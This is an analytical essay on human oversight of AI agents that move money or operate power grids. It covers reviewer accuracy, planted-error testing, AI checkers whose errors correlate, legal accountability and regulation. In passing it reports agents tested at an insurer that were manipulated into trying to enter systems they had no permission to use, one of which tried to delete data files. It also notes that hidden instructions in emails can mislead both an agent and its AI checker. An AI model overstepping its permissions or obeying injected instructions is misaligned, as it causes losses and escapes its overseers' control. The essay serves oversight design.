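Two studies of professional fraud analysts show how much results can depend on a study's set-up. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus and colleagues, tested three methods that show which features of a purchase, such as its shipping address, most affected the model's score. Three analysts reviewed real transactions and were more accurate with explanations. But the researchers had adjusted the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent, and they counted a mistake on a $10 purchase the same as one on a $1,000 purchase.

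Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the work with the same analysts and new transactions. They restored the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They also showed some analysts random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any text would have the same effect. With 500 transactions in each condition, they found no evidence that the three methods helped. They could have missed a modest benefit because the sample of analysts is tiny, but their test is much closer to the actual job.

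Explanations do help in some tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

That condition explains much of the disagreement. An analyst can't tell from a list of features that raised a fraud score whether the cardholder made the purchase. Likewise, if the treasury agent writes that "the supplier notified us of its new account", the officer still doesn't know whether the supplier did. An explanation that put the old and new account numbers side by side, with the address the email came from, would make the forgery easier to spot. It would help because it contains evidence, which the officer could use without any account of the agent's reasoning.

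### Rotation, practice and pay

Attention to a dull task fades quickly. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the pointer missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Moving reviewers to other work between sessions is an obvious remedy, but *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) reports that in simulator training with four American utilities, moving operators between stations made their alarms harder to manage. Uniform terms and help files linked to each alarm could ease this. Alternating reviewing with planning at the same desk may be better than moving people around the room.

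Doing a task by hand now and then seems to make people better at supervising its automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people noticed more automation failures after a short period of manual control. What people practise also matters. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failures without the automation. For a grid operator, the equivalent practice would be to write a whole switching plan once a week before seeing the agent's, since typing commands into SCADA is probably not the skill at risk.

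Training that includes actual failures works better than warning people that failures can happen. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had received wrong advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly, though this didn't eliminate the problem. Fallon's team is preparing a 12-hour course in critical thinking for grid operators, built around simulator exercises, but has not yet published results.

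Pay can change how carefully people review. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) had Indian loan officers assess real past loan applications under different pay schemes. Schemes that strongly rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones led officers to examine applications more carefully and lend more profitably. The effect was weaker when the officers received the money months later.

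A company eventually learns whether an officer was right about a loan, but it often never learns whether an officer was right to reject a payment. Appraisers should therefore judge whether the objection was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. A bonus for each rejection would encourage officers to reject more, and a bonus for each fraud prevented would depend mostly on how many fraudsters wrote to the company that year.

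### Why an approval rate says so little

Before paying for any of these remedies, a company needs to know how good its reviews are. The figure it already has is the share of proposals its reviewers reject:

$$R = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

As before, $p$ is the share of proposals that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that reviewers stop, and $f$ the share of sound proposals that they reject. One number can't reveal three unknowns. These two invented companies have almost the same approval rate:

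| Per 100,000 proposals | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful proposals rejected | 90 | 400 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 500 | 196 |
| Approval rate | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Harmful proposals approved | 10 | 1,600 |

The second company lets through 160 times as many harmful actions, and nothing in its approval log would reveal this until the losses appeared.

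Planted errors supply the missing number. The company puts proposals it knows to be harmful in front of its reviewers and counts how many they stop, which estimates $d$. Airports do something similar with screening software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards. If the company also has a second team recheck a sample of rejections and approvals to estimate $f$, it can work out the agent's own error rate:

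$$p = \frac{R - f}{d - f}$$

The denominator is $J$, which measures how well reviewers distinguish harmful proposals from sound ones. If $J is close to zero, we can learn almost nothing about the agent from their decisions. Even with good reviewers, the estimate is rough when errors are rare. At the first company, $R$ is 0.59% and $f$ is 0.50%, so a small mistake in $f$ could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

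### How many planted errors

The number of harmful proposals needed to test a reviewer depends on the question. Ten are enough to find out whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who catches 70% of harmful proposals in the long run would catch three or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time.

A useful estimate of the catch rate needs many more. The usual 95% margin of error is about

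$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of planted errors. If the true rate is 70%:

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 percentage points |
| 50 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±9 |
| 320 | ±5 |

When reviewers catch all $n$ planted errors, a different formula, $0.05^{1/n}$, gives the lowest plausible catch rate. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) use it in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* for tests of software that holds actions on a simulated grid for approval. Catching 20 out of 20 shows only that the rate is probably above 86%. A team would need 59 catches without a miss to support a claim of 95%, and 299 to support a claim of 99%.

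Each kind of error needs its own estimate, so a company should use most of its tests on the errors that would harm it most.

The treasury officer who reviews 10,000 payments a year could be given 100 planted test payments, about two a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take around eight hours a year. An operator who reviews five switching plans a shift, 150 shifts a year, would need more than 13 years to see 100 planted plans at the same 1% rate, so the grid company has to pool results across its operators and run most of the tests in a simulator.

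In a simulator, trainers can also see how an operator reached an answer. Fallon's team plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with the best sequence. One score divides the number of correct displays opened by that number plus the number of unnecessary and missed displays. An operator who opens four of the five correct displays and one unnecessary one would score 4/6, or 67%. These records can distinguish a lucky rejection from a careful one, and they show whether people miss a bad plan because they never open the right display or because they misread it.

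### Planting errors safely

A planted test payment must not be able to move money. The safest arrangement is a separate test queue that looks the same to the officer but connects to nothing. If tests have to appear among real payments, the gate should mark each one in a field the officer can't see and sign any approval with a key the bank doesn't accept, so that a fault in the marking produces a refused payment. Tests of switching plans should stay in the simulator, because a false plan takes the operator's time away from the real grid and may lead them to act on real equipment.

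Reviewers should know that some items are planted as tests, but not when to expect them. They should learn the result of each test at once, so that an officer who catches a planted fraud doesn't phone the supplier or freeze its account. At least one manager on duty needs to know which items are planted, in case a test has effects nobody foresaw. If a company punishes individual misses, its officers will soon look for signs of a test rather than signs of fraud, so planted errors should copy real past cases as closely as possible.

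Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. In the earlier example, where 1 proposal in 1,000 was harmful, adding one planted error per 100 proposals makes harmful items 11 times as common. Work by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that reviewers will then catch more of them, so the measured rate will overstate how many they catch in periods without tests. But this improvement is also a good reason to keep testing. In that example, only about 3% of the reviewers' rejections were right. With planted errors included and the same catch rate, 28% of rejections would be right, and reviewers would hear about most of those correct rejections within seconds.

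### Simulating a switching action before it happens

Software can check some properties of a proposal far more reliably than a person can. For example, a power-flow simulation calculates how much power each line would carry after a breaker opens. Grid operators also require the resulting grid to withstand the loss of any one further line, transformer or generator, a rule called N−1.

Suppose three identical lines carry 600 megawatts between two cities, and each can carry 320. The grid agent proposes taking one out of service for repairs. The other two would then carry 300 megawatts each, so a simple simulation finds no overload. But if one of those two failed, the last line would carry all 600 megawatts, almost twice its limit. The proposal therefore fails the N−1 test unless operators first adjust power stations so that no more than 320 megawatts flows between the cities. Checking a grid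 with 5,000 components takes about 5,000 such calculations, which control rooms already run every few minutes for the grid's current state.

The gate should run the simulation itself, using the values in the proposal. Mylonas and colleagues built an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid in which a language model chooses among approved analysis tools. In 590 test runs, it chose wrong tools or values 11 times, including three power-flow simulations that were accurate but run for a different hour than the operator had asked about.

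The gate must also release only the plan it simulated. In one of Wenskovitch and colleagues' scenarios, the participant found a plan that removed every violation in the simulator. He then left out one step on the live console because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, and some violations remained.

A simulation will still miss an overload if its breaker record is out of date. An ordinary power-flow study calculates a steady state, so it would not have shown the oscillations that preceded the Iberian blackout or how quickly plants would disconnect as voltage rose.

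### eGridGPT

The American national laboratory's eGridGPT is the best-known attempt to combine a language model with this kind of check. In the design described in *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the operator asks a question, and the model drafts options using live measurements. A digital twin simulates them, and only the workable ones go forward. The operator can add a complication, such as a lost communication link, and run the options again. Another filter then removes any that would cause serious disruption, and the operator decides. The developers leave the final decision to a person because eGridGPT isn't legally accountable and can't carry out its own suggestions.

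No published trial shows how operators perform with eGridGPT. The only result in the 2024 report concerns a clerical task, matching equipment names in two models of the same grid. eGridGPT did in minutes what takes staff several weeks, and a simulation based on its matches closely followed one from the operating model. This result doesn't show whether an operator would notice a bad recommendation. In Kroposki's presentation, the fully automated combination of digital twin and eGridGPT was still a "next step", and Choi's June 2026 presentation showed an alarm dashboard but reported no test by operators. Mylonas and colleagues note that the 2024 report describes checks by simulation and by people, but no mechanism that blocks an action until someone approves it.

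Their own system does have such a mechanism. Across four language models and 1,416 runs, no action that needed approval went ahead without it. When they removed the controls, the same assistant acted without approval in all 45 runs where it should have waited. They haven't tested the system with operators either, but they plan a control-room simulation that will measure, among other things, whether operators catch answers drawn from the wrong source.

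Facilities for such tests are only now appearing. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a system for evaluating language models and agents in power-system settings (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Evaluators can use it to test how an agent behaves, which is different from testing how well an operator supervises one.

### Checking a payment against records

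A payment has no physics to simulate, so software compares it with records instead.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice against purchase order and delivery record | A bill for goods that never arrived | A false account number on a real invoice |
| Account number against the supplier's file | An account that differs from the one on file | A false account that someone has already added to the file |
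| Payee's name against the bank's record of the account holder | An account in a stranger's name | An account in a company name chosen to look like the supplier's |
| Invoice against earlier payments | The same invoice paid twice | A copy with a new invoice number |

The €2.4 million payment would pass the first check and fail the second. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer the name check before a customer sends a euro transfer. A failed check should prompt the usual phone call to the supplier.

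### A second AI model as checker

A second language model might notice odd wording in an email or a conflict between a switching plan and a note in the maintenance log, which power-flow studies and database comparisons cannot detect. It can read every proposal and attachment in seconds, without fatigue, and could have read all 711 warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed. AI approvers also did well in tests by Kodathala and colleagues when the screen showed the exact command.

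A checker also has an easier job if it only needs to object. At an approval gate, a single objection can be enough to send a proposal to a person. Several recent studies instead count votes among AI models, so a correct minority can be outvoted.

The second model may, however, make the same mistakes as the first, because developers train these models on similar text with similar methods. If both read the same email, a forgery or hidden instructions could mislead both. Reviewers may also check less carefully when they see that a second AI has found no problem, which would add to automation bias. Regulators have begun to take positions on AI that oversees AI, and a person may still have to approve the action whatever the checker concludes.

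### How shared errors weaken a second check

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share $m$ of harmful proposals, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that their misses are independent, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same proposals. The chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful proposals and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the harmful proposals that the first one misses, although it catches 90% of harmful proposals overall.

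Correlations of that size are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of questions, about safety, the correlation was 0.60. Models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same one, so buying the checker from another company gave little protection.

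*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine somewhat older models from seven families, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

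The table applies the measured correlations to two checkers that each miss 10%:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Both miss | First checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.6% | 84% |
| 0.21 | Five small open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 2.9% | 71% |
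| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6.0% | 40% |

Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

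A small open-weight model would raise too many false objections to be a useful checker, although the second row of the table seems to favor one. Those models were right only about 66% of the time. If a leading model errs 8% of the time and the small one 34%, on harmful and sound proposals alike, both would miss about 3.6% of harmful proposals. Two leading models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 would both miss 4.8%. But the pair with the small model would object to about 38% of sound proposals, compared with 11% for the two leading models, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the objections.

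None of these studies tested models on switching plans or payments, and none used questions designed to fool the models. Hossain and colleagues warn that when a problem affects only some of the models, the measured correlation between their errors can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. A fraudster who finds wording that deceives one company's model will try it on the others, so the models' errors are probably at least as correlated in fraud cases as in ordinary ones.

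Giving a checker different evidence makes it more independent than using a model from a different company. The second model could receive the supplier's file and payment history, but not the email or the agent's reasons, and look for grounds to refuse. Power-flow studies and name checks are more independent still, because they don't fail for the same reasons as a language model. For the largest actions, the human reviewer should decide before seeing the second model's conclusion.

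The company can then send planted errors through the whole chain and count how many go undetected. If the second model and the officer each miss 10%, both should miss about one of 100 planted errors if their misses are independent, and five or six if the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

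## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

If the forged invoice gets past the second model and the treasury officer, the €2.4 million is lost. Whether it is fair to blame the officer depends on what the officer could have done to prevent the loss. Blaming the officer would be easy either way, because the log records who clicked "approve" and when.

### Authority, ability and liability

Authority to approve is a permission that a company or a rule gives to a person. Ability to prevent harm is whether that person, with the evidence and time available, would probably have stopped a bad action. Liability determines who pays or faces punishment afterwards. All of these may have belonged to much the same people when a clerk who knew the supplier filled in a paper transfer form. With an AI agent they can easily come apart:

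| Party | Authority to approve | Ability to prevent the loss | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury officer | Yes | Good with time to phone the supplier, otherwise poor | Discipline at work, rarely the money itself |
| Head of treasury | Decides who may approve | Good, by requiring the phone call and hiring enough staff to make it | Answers to the board |
| Vendor of the agent | No | Some, for instance by showing the old account number beside the new one | Whatever the contract allows, often little |
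| Bank | No | Some, through the check of the payee's name | A refund if it failed to make a required check and the money went astray as a result |
| Manufacturer | Through its staff | Through all of the above | The rest of the loss |

The agent isn't in the table because it is not a legal person and has nothing to pay with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay.

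Suing the vendor may not help the manufacturer much either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company that has sent its money to a fraudster would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist M. C. Elish, describes how a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

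One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when a relief valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

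An approval gate could create a moral crumple zone efficiently, because it records who approved each harmful action and when. The company can then produce the log and say that a qualified person made the decision.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A test car running Uber's driving software hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but didn't identify her or predict her path in time. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

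This looks like a moral crumple zone, and Elish's concept is useful for noticing that Uber had given a lone person a monotonous job that invites carelessness. But the driver was still careless, and American accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

Accident investigators sometimes separate individual fault from organizational fault with a substitution test, which asks whether other competent people with the same information and time would have done the same. A company that plants errors to test its approval officers already has part of the answer. If its officers miss 80% of forgeries as good as the one that got through, the officer who approved it did what most colleagues would have done, and the fault lies with whoever kept the approval process running that way. If they miss only 5%, it is reasonable to examine that officer's conduct.

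Regulators can hold a firm responsible for failing to prevent an employee's error. After the London trader's error in 2022, British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million for failings in its controls.

### Control without a person at the button

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The tracing condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

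Suppose an AI agent for the grid proposes opening a line to stop a cascading outage, and the operator has eight seconds to decide. The operator reads the line's name and approves. The agent's breaker record is out of date, and a second line overloads.

Tracking fails here because neither the agent nor the operator responded to a relevant fact, the position of the breaker. The agent had the wrong record, and the operator could not check it against anything in eight seconds. Adding a person therefore did not make the system respond to any more facts.

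The action can't be traced to the operator either. The operator may know the agent well and accept responsibility for the shift, but nobody can work out in eight seconds what opening a line will do to a large grid. The engineers who set the deadline could have used a simulator to find this out beforehand. If they understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it, the action traces to them. If the vendor, the integrator and the grid company each understood only their own part, it traces to nobody, even if people at all three signed the approval documents.

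Neither condition requires a person to be present when the action happens. A relay can meet both if it responds to the current on the line and if an engineer who understands the grid chose its settings. Requiring a person to approve the relay's action within eight seconds would give people no more control over it, but that person could then be blamed for the outcome.

Tracking is hard to verify for a learned model because nobody can list everything in an email that a language model might respond to, whereas an engineer can state exactly which measurements a relay responds to.

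### Rules for the grid

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though Skitka's experiments suggest that this is a modest safeguard. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

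None of these rules generally requires a person to approve each action in advance. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so an operator who watches the system and can stop it might be enough. The article requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

The Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. A recital in the 2024 text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that detects and relieves dangerous overloads could well qualify, while one that schedules the battery to earn more money probably doesn't, even though both may send the battery the same command. The grid agent does some of each, so its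 owner would need legal advice.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone changes their design significantly, which gives companies a reason to buy early and avoid significant design changes.

NERC's standards have long been binding on grid companies in North America, and they cover people's authority rather than AI. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator (the company) to act to keep its area reliable, directly or by instructing others. Power stations and local utilities must follow its instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. PER-003 requires the people who do this work in real time to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and must maintain.

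NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so if the grid agent sent a power station a command to raise its output without any person involved, the station probably wouldn't be obliged to comply. Operators therefore have a strong practical reason to issue the instruction themselves. But no NERC standard requires a person to approve every switching action.

TOP-001 has one rule that resembles an approval gate. It requires companies to give their operators the authority to approve planned outages of the monitoring and control equipment the operators rely on. If that equipment included the grid agent, the IT department could not take it down for an update during a storm without the control room's approval. This is a good use of human approval because the work can wait and the operator knows things about the day's conditions that the IT department doesn't.

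Penalties under these standards can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and the company pays them. An individual operator may still lose a job or a reputation, but the fines at least fall on the party that chooses the tools and the staffing.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, by contrast, is only advice. It warns against letting language models make safety decisions and recommends keeping a person in the loop for important decisions. It also favours designs that send data from the control system to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that system. A utility that ignores the guidance breaks no law, but after an accident it might have trouble explaining why to a court or regulator.

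### Rules for finance

Trading and payments are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but the treasury agent does neither. The strictest rules for trading agents are older ones that never mention AI agents, such as the Market Access Rule and RTS 6.

American brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them under the SEC. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, from December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human validation and approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's rule on supervision binds brokers whatever tools they use, so a broker that let an agent trade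 unsupervised could breach it.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate the world's securities markets, published an AI toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit is for supervisors, so it affects firms through the questions examiners ask. It also covers using AI to judge other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

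When American regulators revised their guidance for banks on managing model risk in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In its *Response to Consultation* on the Financial Stability Board's draft, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes this as a widening gap between what firms deploy and what anyone supervises.

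That draft, from June 2026, contained some quite concrete suggestions. The Financial Stability Board described firms requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a set value, and keeping agents from reaching payment systems directly. It also recommended investigating reviewers who always approve, and rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. The final report followed on 15 October 2026, with stronger recommendations on agents:

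| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | Firms define which actions need approval, such as high-risk ones or steps outside the agent's original scope | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the use's materiality, risk and autonomy | More intensive human oversight will be critical |
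| How to regard agents | Adapt personnel controls to treat them as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |
| Legal force | None | None |

CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board made these changes because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

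Dropping the term "synthetic employees" was sensible because a good record is a weaker reason to trust an agent than an employee. A manager can check an employee less closely after 500 honestly handled invoices, since the next will probably be handled honestly too, but an agent with the same record may act quite differently when one email contains hidden instructions. Agents' actions and capabilities can also shift when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to the final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm should therefore review its triggers for human approval whenever its agent gets a new tool, as well as once a year.

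DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that tested its AI agents and found they could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent also tried to delete data files. A rule that requires approval only above a certain amount of money would not have covered either action. A risk-based rule is therefore better, but it leaves firms to decide what counts as risk, and they may define it very narrowly.

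### The case for approving each high-impact action

Supporters of human approval for each high-impact action can argue that some harm is irreversible and happens too fast for anyone to respond. Better Markets calls speed the distinctive danger of agents. It wants a strong presumption against full autonomy when an agent moves customers' money or makes decisions with legal consequences for them. The company would have to justify full autonomy, so that customers don't find out afterwards that nobody was checking the agent's actions.

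The argument holds even if reviewers aren't very good. The $5 million payment in the earlier example was worth reviewing even with a catch rate of 60%. A person can also collect evidence that the software doesn't have, for example by phoning a supplier.

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on rules that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt one it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and that it lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the person doing the checking.

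If a grid company's agent proposed a dangerous switching plan once in every 200 attempts, the company ought to fix or withdraw the agent. But if an operator must approve each plan, managers may decide that the problem is under control without measuring how many of the dangerous plans operators catch.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems have many roles besides correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, keeping it going when the machine fails, or giving an affected person someone to deal with. An approval gate that delays a suspicious payment until Monday may do some good even if the officer never spots the forgery, because the real supplier might call in the meantime. They advise stating which role the person has and then designing for it. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human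 Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes organising oversight around that, for instance with collective decisions and limited terms.

These replies don't really justify a rule that only demands "human oversight", but Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions either. He would make agencies show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit it to public review before adopting the algorithm. His own evidence comes from government decisions about people, such as who should stay in jail before trial, where officials often have no equivalent of calling the supplier. His objection is therefore strongest against approval gates that nobody has tested. Testing reviewers with planted errors would provide the evidence he wants, though hardly any published rule requires it.

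### The case for accountability for outcomes

In discussions with the Bank of England, firms have argued that a company should be accountable for what its AI does, and that limits and monitoring should replace human approval of each step. A company knows its own systems better than a regulator does, and a fixed approval rule may be out of date within a year. Some anti-fraud systems also work too fast for a person to approve each decision. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, similarly asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its practices proportionate and based on principles, and warned against turning them into prescriptive rules.

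The draft partly supported this view by accepting that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, as long as firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also lends it some support by raising doubts about approving every action.

Accountability also works better when the person held responsible has power over the system. Under Britain's rules for senior managers in finance, regulators can punish an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, and many couldn't use their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier. Unlike someone in a moral crumple zone, who is blamed for failures they had little power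 to prevent, he had months to ask questions and the authority to postpone the move.

Better Markets wants something similar for AI. Every high-risk use would have a named senior owner, who could not pass the responsibility to a vendor and would keep it even for decisions nobody could explain. This can be combined with approval gates. It would fix the tracing problem in the eight-second example by naming a responsible person before the agent starts work, although that person might not understand the agent.

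Accountability for outcomes is weakest when the harm is larger than the company. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a party that can't pay for all the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. In simplified form, the harm that the company takes into account is

$$q \cdot \min(L, A)$$

where $L$ is the harm, $A$ is what the company has to lose, and $q$ is the chance that anyone holds it liable. Suppose a blackout would cost $10 billion and the grid company has $2 billion. A $5 million precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a blackout by 0.1 percentage points saves society $10 million a year on average. Even if the company is certain to be held liable, it saves only $2 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution.

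The manufacturer's treasury doesn't have this problem, because it would be losing its own money. A bank handling customers' money falls in between, depending on whether it has to repay them.

Sometimes no firm is clearly at fault. Better Markets cites an October 2025 cryptocurrency crash in which simultaneous selling by algorithms led to about $19.3 billion in forced sales within an hour. Holding each firm accountable for its own outcomes does little if every firm can say its own selling was reasonable.

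### The case for advice only

The most cautious position is to let AI advise the people who run safety-critical equipment but give it no way to control that equipment. CISA's partners come close to this position for language models. An agent with no connection to the breakers can't open one, even if it is mistaken, hacked or misled by a document, and checking the wiring and permissions is enough to prove this. Operators who do the work themselves also keep more of their skills.

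The strongest argument for it concerns evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels of reliability. For a function that runs continuously, even the lowest allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Using the 95% bound for an event that has not yet happened, a company would need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-5}} = 300{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

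of operation without a dangerous failure to support that claim by experience alone. That is 34 years for one agent. Fifty identical agents could do it in about eight months, but a new version of the model would restart the count, and vendors release new versions about that often. Relays and simple controllers can meet such standards because engineers can analyse how they fail, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

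Confining AI to advice prevents an agent from acting alone, but people can still follow bad recommendations. Automation bias affects advice as much as proposals. If the operator types the agent's plan into SCADA unchanged, the result is the same as clicking "approve", except that typing adds a chance of hitting the wrong breaker. An approval gate might even be safer, because it can check the exact command and run a simulation first, while a typed command may skip both.

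### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is empirical. The case for requiring human approval of each action depends on how many harmful proposals trained operators and treasury officers stop at realistic error rates, and nobody has published that figure for either group. If operators caught 80% of dangerous switching plans in a simulator, Green's objection to control-room approvals would be much weaker. If they caught 15%, a company that relied on their approval would be doing what he describes.

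The case for outcomes and limits depends on whether instruments can detect the harm early and whether the responsible company can pay for it. Small battery changes meet both conditions, but a regional blackout meets neither. Better Markets and the banks may disagree partly because they are thinking of different losses. A bank that makes a bad trade with its own capital bears the loss itself, while a customer whose savings disappear has to seek compensation from someone else.

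Limiting an AI agent to advice has little downside if existing automation already handles the seconds in which people can't act. Existing automation didn't do that in the Iberian blackout. An AI agent with control of the shunt reactors might have connected them in time, but so might an ordinary automatic switch that responds to high voltage. Engineers could have tested the switch, and it wouldn't have needed anyone's approval on the day. Before a grid company gives an agent control to gain speed, it should find out whether a simpler device would be fast enough.
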